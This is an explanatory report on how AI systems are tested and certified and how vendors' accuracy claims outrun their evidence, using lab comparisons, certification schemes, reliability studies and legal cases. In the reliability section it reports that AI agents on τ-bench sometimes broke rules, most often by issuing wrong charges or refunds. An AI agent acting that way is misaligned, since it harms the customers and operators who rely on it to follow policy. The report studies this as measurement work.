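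The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system of outside assessment could miss the most important risks or protect companies more than the public, though it doesn't reject such assessment. Its example is a 2021 New York City law that requires audits of AI hiring tools but seems to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much. A certificate can also limit legal liability. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Multistakeholder regulatory organizations* (2025) explains that an early version of SB 813 would have given civil immunity for harms caused by certified models. That would have given developers a strong reason to look for the most lenient certifier.

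Competition between verifiers is the weakest part of the case for licensing. It improves testing methods only if clients want stricter tests, and the clients are developers, who usually want to pass. The threat of losing a license counteracts this, but catastrophes are rare, so poor work may go unnoticed for a long time. Licensing seems worth having if the government can check verifiers' work before anything goes wrong, and older fields have a well-tried way of doing this for laboratories.

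### How laboratories in older fields come to agree

Two hospitals that measure the cholesterol in the same blood sample should get results close enough that a doctor can ignore which laboratory did the work. Laboratories achieve this in three main ways.

Accreditation bodies assess testing and calibration laboratories against ISO/IEC 17025, an international standard for their competence. They examine whether a laboratory has trained staff, suitable methods, calibrated equipment and safeguards for its impartiality, and whether it can state the uncertainty of its results. Accreditation applies to particular tests, so competence in measuring cholesterol does not qualify a laboratory for accreditation in drug testing. Similarly, accreditation for testing speech recognition would not show that a laboratory can test an AI system's knowledge of biological weapons.

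Laboratories also use reference materials, which are samples with well-established values. NIST, for example, sells frozen human serum with certified cholesterol levels. A laboratory measures the serum as if it came from a patient, and if the result is wrong, it knows there is a problem in its procedure. The nearest AI equivalent might be an open-weight model with fixed software and a known score or, for checking automated graders, a set of answers that experts have already marked. Neither is as good as serum, because developers may train on published answers, and a reference model that is useful today may soon be too weak to reveal faults in a test of much stronger systems.

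The third way is a comparison between laboratories, in which an organiser sends the same item to all of them. Suppose five laboratories test agent A on the same 200 letters and report 62, 60, 61, 63 and 48% correct. The organiser takes the median, 61, as the assigned value X, and decides in advance that a competent laboratory's results should have a standard deviation σ of about 3 points. Each result x then gets a score:

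z = (x − X)/σ

By convention, a z-score between −2 and 2 is satisfactory, and one below −3 or above 3 calls for action. The first four laboratories have satisfactory scores, but the fifth has a score of −4.3. It might find that its harness rejects tool calls with a missing bracket, which the other laboratories' harnesses accept.

These comparisons also show how much of the variation comes from the laboratories. If s_r is the standard deviation of repeated results within one laboratory and s_L is the standard deviation between laboratories, then a single result from a random laboratory has the standard deviation

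s_R = √(s_r² + s_L²)

With s_r = 2 points and s_L = 4, s_R is 4.5 points. Two laboratories that test the same agent once each will differ by up to 1.96 × √2 × 4.5, or about 12 points, in 95% of cases. If one laboratory reports 62% for agent A and another reports 58% for agent B, the gap is therefore almost no evidence that A is better. Running each test a hundred times would only reduce the 12 points to 11, because repetition doesn't remove a difference between laboratories. Having one laboratory test both agents works much better, because its peculiarities will largely cancel out unless they affect one agent more than the other.

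Agreement between laboratories doesn't make a test valid. If five laboratories all use the same faulty answer key, they will agree on a wrong score.

### The joint testing exercises

Government institutes tried an early version of such comparisons in November 2024, when the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science) ran its first joint exercise. Experts from the US, the UK and Singapore led tests of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on academic knowledge, multilingual ability and "closed-domain hallucination", which means making claims that a supplied text doesn't support. They found that small differences in method could affect the results, even though everyone was testing the same model.

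The second exercise, in early 2025, covered two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B, in ten languages: Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu. The participants translated more than 6,000 prompts about privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaks, which are attempts to get round a model's safeguards. Both people and a language model marked the answers. According to the Network's report, *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*, the strength of safeguards varied between languages and types of harm. People and the automated grader also disagreed, and the grader's reliability varied. The participants recommended translations that fit the local culture, more thorough testing of the grader's instructions and clearer guidelines for human markers.

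Those recommendations show why the safety results are hard to interpret. Different people generally mark the Telugu and French answers, so a gap between the languages may partly reflect stricter markers. Having several teams mark the same answers in the same language would help separate differences in marking from differences in safety.

In July 2025 the Network published a third exercise, this time on agents. Singapore led one part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, including tests in several languages, and the UK led another on cybersecurity. The participants used tasks from public benchmarks but focused on problems of method and didn't try to rank the models, according to *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*. This was sensible for such a new kind of test, but it means the exercises are still quite different from the cholesterol model, because they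 don't grade each institute against an assigned value and an institute with an odd result wouldn't lose anything like an accreditation.

### A certified process and a measured product

Accreditation concerns a laboratory's competence, while the certificates that AI vendors display usually concern the vendor's management processes. ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and procedures by which an organisation governs its AI. The organisation must assess risks and its systems' effects on people, train staff, monitor performance, run internal audits and correct problems. An annex lists 38 controls, and the organisation must explain which it applies and which it omits. A certifier then checks the documents, interviews staff and looks for evidence that people follow the procedures.

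None of this sets a minimum score for any product. The makers of two referral agents can both properly hold the certificate even if one agent handles 62% of letters correctly and the other 90%, provided that each maker measures performance and acts on the results as its procedures require.

A buyer can easily mistake certification of a vendor's management system for certification of its product. A vendor might put "ISO/IEC 42001 certified" on the product page, beside the accuracy figure and under a heading such as "trustworthy AI". All of this may be true, but a busy clinic manager will probably conclude that somebody independent has tested the agent. ISO/IEC 17021-1, which covers bodies that certify management systems, forbids the use of their marks on a product or in any way that suggests the product itself conforms. This rule is harder to apply to a website where the company and its product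 share a name than to physical packaging.

The certificate has some value because a hosted agent can change after a test, and a maker with good procedures is more likely to notice when an update has made the agent worse. The clinic should treat the certificate as modest evidence of how the maker will handle future problems, and ask for a separate test of the current version.

### A Swiss scheme for certifying products

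Product certification is supposed to fill this gap. *AI Assessment in Practice* describes a scheme that Forster, Schilling and colleagues are developing with the Swiss certification company CertX. They analysed 38 laws, standards and guidance documents and turned them into objectives, each with one or more "means of compliance". These can be processes the applicant must have, documents it must keep or technical methods it must apply. The researchers selected 95 technical methods for assessing properties such as robustness and explainability.

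The process starts with the system's purpose and its risk level, which can be minimal, limited or high, as in the EU's AI Act. The applicant makes the first risk assessment and the certifier checks it. A higher risk level means a more rigorous evaluation. The evaluation then covers the system's development, testing, deployment and operation. The researchers track the objectives in Jira, a common project management tool, and run many of the technical methods automatically.

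| Aspect | Objectives | Means of compliance |
|---|---|---|
| General | 5 | 14 |
| Human oversight | 62 | 65 |
| Transparency | 29 | 53 |
| Reliability | 36 | 105 |
| Safety | 2 | 6 |
| Cybersecurity | 5 | 17 |

One reliability objective is that the applicant should define performance metrics. To meet it, the maker of a referral agent would have to choose suitable metrics for each main task, such as finding records and flagging urgent letters, and justify its choice. It would also have to state the performance it expects on its training, validation and test data. This objective concerns the product much more directly than a management certificate does, because the certifier has to look at what the agent does and how its maker measured it.

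But the applicant still chooses the metrics and the expected performance, so two makers could both pass with figures the clinic can't compare, like those in the two brochures for AI scribes. The scheme would support comparisons if the certifier set the metric and a shared test for each type of product and printed the score on the certificate.

The scope is also narrower than the word "trustworthiness" suggests. In the version that Forster and colleagues describe, data governance is the next addition, and fairness and privacy are to follow. Some of the methods fit older kinds of AI best. Two of the examples for explaining decisions are showing which branch a decision tree took and naming the most important variables in a linear regression. Neither helps much with a language model that writes its own plans. The researchers note that the software toolkits for such assessments developed largely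 separately from regulation, so it isn't entirely clear how well they suit the purpose.

### European standards and the presumption of conformity

The EU's AI Act imposes duties on providers of high-risk systems. A harmonised standard is a European standard, written at the European Commission's request, that spells out how to meet such duties. Once the Commission has cited the standard in the EU's Official Journal, a system that complies with it has a presumption of conformity, which means that authorities assume it meets the legal requirements the standard covers unless they have evidence that it doesn't. Using the standard is voluntary, and a provider can demonstrate conformity in other ways.

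The standards are late. In 2023 the Commission asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to deliver them by April 2025, but the first draft to reach public enquiry, prEN 18286 on quality management, did so only in October 2025. StandICT.eu's *Improving the trustworthiness of AI systems with a harmonized standard* describes another planned standard, the AI Trustworthiness Framework, which would define common terms and general requirements and refer readers to more detailed standards on accuracy, robustness, data, human oversight, logging and cybersecurity. A vendor that follows a draft doesn't get the presumption of conformity, and neither does one that has only an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate.

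The delay was one reason for postponing the duties. The amendment that postponed them, known as the Digital Omnibus, took effect on 27 July 2026, as the National Law Review reported that month in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The duties now start on 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses that the Act lists separately, such as hiring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover.

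The presumption covers legal compliance and is little evidence of how well a system performs. The Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy but sets no number, and providers must state the accuracy and the metrics in the instructions for use. For most of the separately listed uses, including hiring, the provider carries out the conformity assessment itself, with no outside certifier. Two vendors of software that screens job applicants could therefore both have the presumption even if one product misses twice as many good candidates as the other.

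## Checking whether a result holds in actual use

Even when evaluators compare two systems fairly, under the same conditions and on thousands of secret test items, the system that scores higher may still be the worse choice for a particular clinic. External validity, or whether a result holds in real use, depends on the clinic as well as on the test.

### When the mix of requests changes the winner

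Consider a clinic that wants an AI system to handle patients' messages. Most requests are routine, such as moving an appointment. Others are hard, for example when a patient needs to see two departments on the same day and can't remember which doctor referred them. A laboratory tests two systems on the same messages, with these invented results:

| | Routine requests | Hard requests |
|---|---|---|
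| System A | 98% | 70% |
| System B | 94% | 85% |

If h is the share of requests that are hard, the overall success rates in percent are

A: 98(1 − h) + 70h = 98 − 28h
B: 94(1 − h) + 85h = 94 − 9h

In the laboratory's test, 10% of the requests are hard, and system A scores 95.2% to system B's 93.1%. At a clinic with many elderly patients, half of the requests may be hard, in which case B scores 89.5% and A scores 84%. A scores 4 points higher than B on easy requests but 15 points lower on hard ones, so B overtakes A when more than about 21% of requests are hard.

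Even a clinic where only 10% of requests are hard might prefer B, because failures on hard requests may do more harm. If a failure on a hard request does k times as much harm as a failure on a routine one, the expected harm per 100 requests is 1.8 + 3k for A and 5.4 + 1.5k for B. B has the lower expected harm if k is more than 2.4.

A clinic can make this correction itself if the laboratory publishes the success rate for each type of request. The clinic then counts the hard requests in a sample of its past messages. But a test of 200 messages with 10% hard ones includes only 20 hard messages, so A's 70% would be uncertain by about 20 percentage points either way. Evaluators who expect readers to reweight their results should therefore include a much larger share of hard messages than a typical clinic receives.

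Reweighting also assumes that a system does as well on the clinic's hard requests as on the laboratory's. That may be false if the laboratory's requests were hard because they were long, while the clinic's are hard because patients mix English and Portuguese.

### Solving a task once and solving it every time

An average success rate also doesn't show whether a system fails on the same requests each time. Researchers use two measures to find out. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds, and pass∧k is the chance that all k succeed. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, then

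pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ
pass∧k = pᵏ

If a system has a 70% chance of success on each independent attempt, it has a 99.8% chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts (pass@5) but only a 17% chance of succeeding all five times (pass∧5). A developer who reports pass@5 can make the system look almost perfect, but a patient who asks it the same question every week would notice the failures. By contrast, a system that always solves the same 70% of tasks and never solves the rest scores 70% on both measures.

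If the clinic handles each message only once, these two systems will make the same number of mistakes on average. Consistency still matters because staff can learn which requests the second system always gets wrong and handle those themselves. With the first system, they would have to check everything. Inconsistency can also be unfair. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an airline's agent that, given the same request and the same policy, approves a refund in three out of five attempts and denies it in the other two.

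The outcome consistency score is the average of (2p − 1)² over the tasks, where p is a task's success rate across several runs. A task that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, one that succeeds half the time scores 0, and the refund request scores 0.04.

This measure also helps assess the objection that reliability is redundant because a sufficiently accurate agent will also be reliable. An agent with 99% accuracy must have a consistency score of at least 0.96, but one with 70% accuracy can score anywhere from 0.16 to 1. The objection is therefore right about nearly perfect agents, at least for consistency, but accuracy is a poor indicator of consistency for other agents.

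### How reliability moved as accuracy rose

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks that involve web browsing, files and several steps of reasoning, while τ-bench simulates an airline's customer service. The researchers ran every task five times, and also tested the agents with reworded instructions, changed data formats and deliberate faults in the tools. According to Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), an earlier version of the study with 14 models took more than 500 benchmark runs.

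The study's twelve metrics fall into four groups:

| Dimension | What the metrics measure |
|---|---|
| Consistency (4 metrics) | Whether repeated runs have the same outcome, use the same kinds of action, take them in the same order and need similar resources |
| Robustness (3) | How much accuracy the agent keeps when tools fail, data formats change or someone rewords the request |
| Predictability (3) | Whether the agent's stated confidence matches its success rate, whether confidence is higher for successes than for failures, and a Brier score that combines the two |
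| Safety (2) | How often the agent breaks a rule, and how severe the violations are |

The overall reliability score is the average of the first three dimensions. The researchers report safety separately because an average could hide a rare disaster.

Accuracy rose steadily over the 24 months, but overall reliability improved only moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. Outcome consistency remained low, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Most agents handled broken tools well, but many did worse when someone merely reworded the request. Newer models broke fewer rules on τ-bench, where the most common violation was a wrong charge or refund.

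The newer models' stated confidence also matched their average success rate better, but on GAIA it had not become noticeably better at predicting which tasks they would fail. A system that is right 90% of the time and reports 90% confidence on every message is perfectly calibrated, but a clinic can't use that confidence to decide which replies to check.

The slow rise in the overall score is partly a result of the method, because robustness to faults and changed formats was already close to the maximum and had little room to improve. However, Ren and colleagues found that the Brier score tends to improve as accuracy rises, which should have pulled reliability up. The low outcome consistency is therefore more convincing evidence than the trend in the overall score.

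The τ-bench results come from only 26 tasks, because earlier research had found errors in the other 24. Removing the faulty tasks made agents look better calibrated, since a wrong answer key makes a confident, correct agent seem overconfident. Rabanser and colleagues also used only one scaffold per benchmark, and setting the temperature to zero where possible may have made the agents look more consistent than they are in normal use. The study gives good reason to measure reliability separately, but a clinic can't use it to judge how reliable a model released this autumn is.

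How much reliability the clinic needs depends on what it lets the system do. An agent that fails unpredictably on 10% of requests may be a useful assistant if staff approve each reply, but unacceptable if its replies go straight to patients.

### A deployer's own test

Deployers can plan their own tests using NIST's draft TEVV-Athlon framework, which was open for comment until 6 October. They use "Events" and "Tools" to produce data on "Blocks", which are related to the concepts they want to measure. For the clinic, an Event might be a trial on old messages, a Tool might be a staff questionnaire, and a Block might cover missed emergencies.

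*NIST Is Offering a New AI Evaluation Framework, Not Another Compliance Checklist* (Marks, 2026) lists the method's four stages: articulate and organize, define and construct, apply and measure, and synthesize and interrogate. The following example shows how the clinic could go through them.

The clinic starts by defining the decision it has to make: whether the system may answer patients without a member of staff checking first. It requires the system to handle at least 90% of requests correctly and miss no more than 1% of emergencies. It also reads 300 recent messages and classes 90 of them (30%) as hard.

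The clinic then writes down what counts as a correct reply and draws 200 routine and 200 hard requests from the past year. By the rule of three, it also needs about 300 emergencies to support the 1% limit, even if the system misses none. It probably doesn't have that many, so its doctors write some, although invented emergencies may be easier to recognise than real ones. The clinic should settle all of this before seeing any results, or it may be tempted to move the limits.

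The clinic first tests the AI system on a copy of its booking system, running each request several times with some of them reworded. It then lets the AI system draft replies to live messages for two weeks while staff answer patients as usual. This trial may reveal problems that the old messages couldn't, such as patients who send photographs or a booking system that slows down on Monday mornings. Staff should write their own replies before they see the drafts, because the drafts may otherwise influence the replies that the clinic compares them with.

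In the last stage, synthesize and interrogate, the clinic works out what the results mean for its decision. If both systems keep their laboratory success rates, A scores 89.6% on the clinic's mix and B scores 91.3%. B seems to pass, but its margin of error is about 2.7 points, so the clinic can't be confident that B's true rate is above 90%.

Suppose the clinic therefore decides that staff will answer the hard requests and the system will answer only the routine ones. A is then the better choice, by 98% to 94%, provided someone can reliably sort the requests before the system replies. The preferred system can change without any new data because the clinic has changed how it will be used.

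Marks, a consultant on governance and risk, suggests asking what the organisation wanted to learn, why it chose these measurements, what assumptions affected the results and what it didn't test. He would ask the same questions about a vendor's results. Marks also reports that the draft recommends several complementary methods, including real-world testing, and warns about Goodhart's law. He worries most that companies will turn the framework into another checklist and be satisfied once they can show that they completed it.

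### What people add to a test

NIST's ARIA programme (Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI) tried combining several methods. Five organisations submitted seven applications to its pilot, according to Amironesei, Godil and colleagues. There were three scenarios: giving information about a television series without spoilers, planning meals that fit someone's diet, and planning a trip. NIST tested the applications at three levels:

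- In model testing, an application answers a fixed set of prompts. The meal planner, for instance, had to explain how to make hamburgers and hot dogs for a vegetarian, for someone with a nut allergy and for a person with coeliac disease.
- In red-teaming, people try to make the application break its rules, for example by including an ingredient that the user can't eat.
- In field testing, people use the application for an ordinary purpose, such as planning a meal that fits their own preferences.

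Assessors annotated 508 of the resulting dialogues, and the human testers filled in questionnaires. In its report on the pilot, NIST (2025) gives example scores for three applications. The scale runs from 0 to 10, and higher scores mean more risk:

| | Application A, travel | Application B, television | Application C, meals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model testing | 0.72 | 2.29 | 6.30 |
| Red-teaming | 2.88 | 3.55 | 3.39 |
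| Field testing | 2.36 | 4.29 | 2.80 |
| Overall | 2.88 | 4.29 | 6.30 |

The travel application looked much less risky when tested with fixed prompts than when ordinary users tried it, but the meal planner looked more than twice as risky with the fixed prompts. The overall score in each column is the worst of the three, so good results at one level don't offset bad results at another.

NIST warns against comparing the columns, because each has a different application and task. Comparing the rows also requires some caution. Model testing used only a few prompts and has no questionnaire, so its score is made up of different components. But the assessors' labels alone show a similar pattern: model testing gives the lowest risk for travel and television and the highest for meals.

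Users and assessors also disagreed in field testing of the travel application, where the users' answers gave a risk score of 1.67 and the assessors' labels gave 3.06. The two groups answered different questions, but the gap may also be partly because travellers can't easily recognise a wrong bus route until they try to take it. This suggests that a clinic shouldn't judge a system only by patient satisfaction.

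Realistic conversations are harder to mark than fixed questions. In 111 of the 964 initial risk assessments, the assessors couldn't determine whether the application had broken its rules. But field testing can show what people actually encounter and, in NIST's words, "whether, how often, and for whom" the interaction does good or harm. For instance, a clinic could learn that its system works well for most patients but often misunderstands those who describe their symptoms indirectly.

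### Tailored tests and common tests

A tailored test fits one clinic's work better than a common test does, but its result is harder to compare with anyone else's.

NIST's TEVV-Athlon draft is for tailored assessments, while its AITE programme runs common ones. In GovCIO Media's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated*, a NIST official says the agency recognises the importance of both approaches. Later versions of ARIA are supposed to let agencies or industries adapt the scores to their own tolerance for risk. That would make the scores more useful within an industry but harder to compare across industries.

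Publishing more detailed results can reduce the conflict. If a common test reports separate success rates for routine and hard requests, a clinic with 10% hard requests and one with 50% can both use it, even though they should buy different systems. The clinics would have to agree on what "hard" means, but that may be easier than agreeing on one mix of requests.

But reweighting the categories of request can't account for everything particular to a clinic, such as an old booking system or receptionists who abbreviate everything. A group of clinics could share a core of several hundred messages for comparing AI systems, and each clinic could add its own messages for local decisions. This costs more than either test alone, and the clinics would have to keep the core unchanged even when it no longer suits them, or run a bridge test to link the old and new versions.

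### What records from real use can show

When evaluators use data from systems in operation, they don't have to ask whether test conditions resemble real use, but organisations usually collect such data for purposes other than evaluation. Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation*, explain this problem using automated driving, where public records contain many crashes and other incidents but don't support a ranking of the companies.

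California has long required companies that test automated cars on public roads to report their mileage and their disengagements, the occasions when the automated system stops driving or a person takes over. A company could have a low disengagement rate because its system is good, but also because it tests on easy roads or tells its drivers to intervene less readily. The historical reports left out some tests, such as those in other states, on private roads and in simulation. California has also changed its reporting rules, so figures from different periods may not be comparable. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles describes the reports as records of individual companies' activity, not as comparisons between companies.

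The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal road safety agency, requires companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving or advanced driver assistance. A crash is closer to what people mean by danger than a disengagement is. But some reports are incomplete or unverified, several can describe the same crash, and some companies can find out more than others about what happened. The reports also don't adjust for how far each company's cars drove.

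An invented example shows how much these gaps matter:

| | Company X | Company Y |
|---|---|---|
| Reported crashes | 40 | 33 |
| Miles driven | 20 million | 10 million |
| Crashes per million miles | 2.0 | 3.3 |
| On suburban roads | 16 in 16 million miles (1.0) | 1 in 2 million miles (0.5) |
| On city streets | 24 in 4 million miles (6.0) | 32 in 8 million miles (4.0) |

Company Y has fewer crashes than Company X, but more per mile. Yet Y has the lower crash rate both in the city and on other roads. Its overall rate is higher only because it drives mostly in the city, where both companies crash more often. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox.

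Now suppose X's sensors record every minor bump, while Y learns of only 60% of its crashes. Y's true rate on city streets would then be about 6.7 per million miles, worse than X's. Nobody could discover this from the reported crashes and mileage alone, however many miles the cars drove.

Studies that adjust for mileage are much better evidence. Kusano and colleagues, for example, compared crashes over 7.14 million miles of Waymo driving with estimates for human drivers. Lin and colleagues point out that the conclusions still depend on how the researchers built the human comparison and on where and under what conditions the cars drove. Waymo, which was involved in the analysis, had mileage data that outsiders lacked but also an obvious interest in the result. Excluding operators would make many such studies impossible, so Lin and colleagues recommend open methods, controlled access to the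 data and independent replication.

Severe crashes are so rare that it takes hundreds of millions of miles to show a difference between self-driving cars and human drivers. If human drivers had one fatal crash per 100 million miles, a company's self-driving cars would need to drive about 300 million miles without one to show with 95% confidence, by the rule of three, that their rate was lower. A study of 7 million miles can therefore provide some evidence about common crashes but almost none about fatal ones.

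Lin and colleagues propose an "evaluation contract", a statement of what must be true before anyone uses operational data to compare systems. Applied to cars, it would require:

1. A definition of the property in question, with a reason to think that the recorded event measures it (construct validity again).
2. A measure of exposure, such as miles driven, for every company.
3. Matching roads, places, weather and traffic, or an adjustment for the differences, with no conclusions about conditions that the data don't cover.
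4. The same rules for what counts as an event, and a similar chance of detecting one.
5. A public account of who held the data, who chose the comparison and whether outsiders could check it.

These requirements seem right, but this position paper doesn't specify how closely the conditions must match. It acknowledges that the contract is conceptual and that using it outside driving needs more research. Its most practical advice is to plan the records before deployment, because a company that hasn't logged its exposure from the start may be unable to reconstruct it later.

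Ranking the two message systems by the incidents that clinics report would raise the same problems. The more popular system would probably have more incidents because it handles more messages. Clinics that check every reply would also find more mistakes than clinics that check none, so a system could look worse because its customers are more careful. Incident reports would still be useful for finding and fixing particular faults.

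To estimate how often a system fails, each clinic could have staff mark a random sample of its replies every month, using the same rules. A clinic that can run both systems could assign each incoming message to A or B at random, so that both would get the same mix of patients and work with the same booking system and staff. The result would apply directly to that clinic, but another clinic with a different mix of messages would have to reweight it.

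## Claims that went further than the measurements

Buyers usually learn of a test result through the vendor's advertising, which can claim far more than the test measured. They can rarely compare the claim with the test, but in a few cases a regulator, a court or a group of researchers has done so publicly.

### A detector tested on research abstracts

Workado, an Arizona company formerly called Content at Scale AI, sold a tool for detecting AI-written text. The company claimed on its website that the tool "can predict with 98.3% accuracy whether your content is human or AI-generated", including text from ChatGPT, GPT-4, Claude and Bard. Workado aimed it mainly at marketers, students and other writers, who could pay $49 a month for unlimited checks.

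The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which acts against deceptive advertising, examined the evidence for this figure. According to the FTC's *Complaint* of August 2025, Workado had neither built nor tested the underlying model. Students in Norway had trained it for an undergraduate thesis and released it publicly online. Their training data was research abstracts, half written by people and half by ChatGPT. Sivesind and Winje report in *Machine-generated text-detection by fine-tuning of language models* that the model was 98.2% accurate on such abstracts. They label this result "in-domain", meaning that the test used the same kind of text as the training.

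The students had also tested the model on non-academic writing and published the results, which were much worse. On a mix of human and AI-written texts, its best accuracy was 74.5%, and it recognised only 53.2% of the AI-written ones. The students had reported their work properly, but Workado advertised the academic figure to people who wrote marketing copy.

If half of the non-academic texts were by people and both figures come from the same test, the detector correctly identified about 96% of the human texts. Out of 1,000 texts, it would miss 234 of the 500 by AI and wrongly flag 21 of the 500 by people, for a total of 255 mistakes. A detector with 98.3% accuracy would make 17. Workado promoted the tool to marketers who wanted to know whether their AI-written copy sounded "robotic". For them the worst mistake was being told that AI-written copy passed as human, and the detector made that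 mistake on nearly half of the AI texts.

The company settled without admitting or denying the allegations. It had to send its subscribers an email, worded by the FTC, saying that it had stopped making the claims and wouldn't make new ones without proof.

### One severe error in 100,000 summaries

Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sells software that summarises hospital patients' records for doctors and nurses. It advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 in 100,000, where a hallucination is a false or misleading statement by the AI. Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising* reports that at least four major Texas hospitals used the product. After an investigation, the attorney general's office called the advertised rates "likely inaccurate", but neither Fierce Healthcare nor the law firms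 that summarised the settlement mention a rate that the state measured itself.

In August 2023, Pieces Technologies (2023) announced that it had generated over a million summaries for more than 72,000 patients, with a severe hallucination rate below 0.1%, or 1 in 1,000. It didn't define "severe" or say how many summaries anyone had checked. One line of the announcement gives the rate as "<.001", without a percent sign. The later rate that Texas objected to was below 0.001%, which is 100 times lower. Pieces may have improved its software that much or changed what it counted, but mistakenly adding a percent sign to "<.001" would produce the same difference.

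By the rule of three, showing a rate below 1 in 100,000 takes about 300,000 independent cases without a failure. A reviewer has to compare each summary with the patient's record. At five minutes per summary, this would take 25,000 hours, or more than 12 years of full-time work for one person. If the reviewers found one severe error, they would need about 474,000 cases. Supporting the rate in the 2023 announcement would take only 3,000 cases without a failure, or about six weeks of one person's time.

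Pieces had produced enough summaries, but they weren't independent. Each patient had about 14, and an error in Monday's summary can easily reappear on Tuesday. In the extreme case, where all of a patient's summaries are right or wrong together, the million summaries would count as only 72,000 cases. Even if none contained an error, they would support an upper bound of only 1 in 24,000 on the error rate.

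Pieces told HIPAA Journal that it "vigorously denies any wrongdoing" and that it had stated its rate accurately. It also complained that the attorney general's press release misrepresented the agreement. Texas didn't prove in court that the rate was false, and the company may have had better evidence than it published. But a hospital couldn't tell from the advertisement how many summaries anyone had checked.

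### Legal research without hallucinations

LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw, have long dominated legal research in the US. Both began selling AI tools that retrieve legal documents and then have a language model write an answer from them, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". Thomson Reuters said that "we avoid [hallucinations] by relying on the trusted content within Westlaw".

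Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination-Free?*, point out that neither company had published evidence for such statements, so they ran their own test. They prepared 202 questions and registered them publicly before using them, so that they could not keep only the ones the tools got wrong. There were 80 general legal questions, 70 whose answers depended on the place or date, 22 that contained a false premise, and 30 that asked for simple facts such as who wrote an opinion.

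The researchers marked the answers by hand. They counted an answer as hallucinated if it contained a false statement or cited a source that didn't support it, and as incomplete if it didn't address the question or gave no source. Another marker, who hadn't seen the first marks, agreed with them on 85.4% of a sample of 48 answers. The results date from spring 2024:

| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Average length in words |
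|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | Over 1 in 6 | 219 |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 41% | 25% | 1 in 3 | 350 |
| Ask Practical Law AI (Thomson Reuters) | 19% | 62% | Over 1 in 6 | 175 |

Ask Practical Law AI seems as safe as Lexis+ AI in the fourth column mainly because it so often failed to give a complete answer. About 21% of Lexis+ AI's complete answers contained a hallucination, compared with roughly 45% for each of the Thomson Reuters tools. Westlaw's answers were longer, so they contained more statements that could be wrong, and one false statement was enough to count against the whole answer.

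Retrieving real documents didn't prevent these errors, because the tools could still misread a document or choose the wrong one. Westlaw's tool wrote that the Nebraska Supreme Court had reversed the US Supreme Court on a matter of federal law, which no state court can do. Lexis+ AI presented a rule as still valid and cited the case that had overturned it.

Much of the dispute is about what "hallucination" means. When Magesh and colleagues asked Lexis+ AI about notable opinions by Luther A. Wilgarten, a fictional judge, it linked to a real case by another judge. That citation is "hallucination-free" if the term only means that the link leads to a real case. As they observe, a tool that linked to *Brown v. Board of Education* in every answer would meet this standard too. Two Thomson Reuters executives also used the word differently. One seemed to use it only for invented cases, statutes and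 regulations, while the other used it for any answer that sounds plausible but is completely false.

*“Hallucinations” by West & Lexis AI?* (2026), an article in the online law and technology journal LLRX, collects the companies' replies, neither of which came with a public test. Thomson Reuters said its internal tests showed a lower rate, and offered to work with the researchers on benchmarks. LexisNexis had by then released a new version, and said it promised real linked citations, "not perfection".

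With 202 questions, a reported rate of 17% is uncertain by about 5 percentage points either way, and 33% by about 6.5. The mix of questions also probably differs from what lawyers usually ask. But the tools hallucinated often on the general questions too, so the mix can't explain the whole result.

### A brief that cited real cases

A brief can be "hallucination-free" in the narrow sense and still mislead a court. In *United States v. Farris*, decided in April 2026, a federal appeals court examined a brief that a lawyer's office had prepared with Westlaw's CoCounsel. According to LLRX, the cases in the brief existed, but it contained false quotations and misleading legal arguments. The court held that the lawyer had failed in his duties by leaving staff to supervise the AI's work.

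In 2023 Casetext, which first developed CoCounsel, made the unusually strong claim that "CoCounsel does not make up facts, or 'hallucinate'", because it answered only from reliable sources or not at all. Thomson Reuters later bought Casetext, and LLRX dates the release of the Westlaw product to August 2025. The lawyer's office appears to have used that product after its release, so the 2023 claim and the brief probably concern quite different software.

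The decision shows that a statement like Casetext's is too strong for the current product, because one counterexample is enough to disprove a claim that a system never does something. But the court was judging a lawyer, not CoCounsel, and one bad brief can't show how often the product makes mistakes, since nobody knows how many accurate briefs it helped to write.

### Gaps between tests and claims

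| Gap | Where it appeared | What a buyer could ask |
|---|---|---|
| Tested on one kind of input and claimed for all | Workado's detector | Were the test items like mine? |
| Tested on an earlier or different version | Meta's leaderboard score for Llama 4 | Is the tested version the one on sale? |
| A process described as a result | The legal research tools; Ontario's approved AI scribes | What did anyone measure after the process? |
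| Absence of evidence offered as safety | The low number of edits to Pieces's summaries | How many cases did someone check, and how closely? |
| Comparison with a weak or differently treated rival | Pieces's summaries against ordinary medical records | Did both sides face the same task and the same marking? |

The Llama 4 score is the clearest example of a claim about the wrong version, because people couldn't download the model that earned the score. An old claim can mislead buyers in the same way if they still find it online after the vendor has replaced the product.

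It is easy to mistake a process for a result because the process often sounds more impressive. LexisNexis said that every prompt passes through at least "five crucial checkpoints", but a lawyer cannot tell from this how many errors remain afterwards. Ontario's approval of AI scribes had a similar weakness because much of the assurance about privacy and security came from the vendors' own statements.

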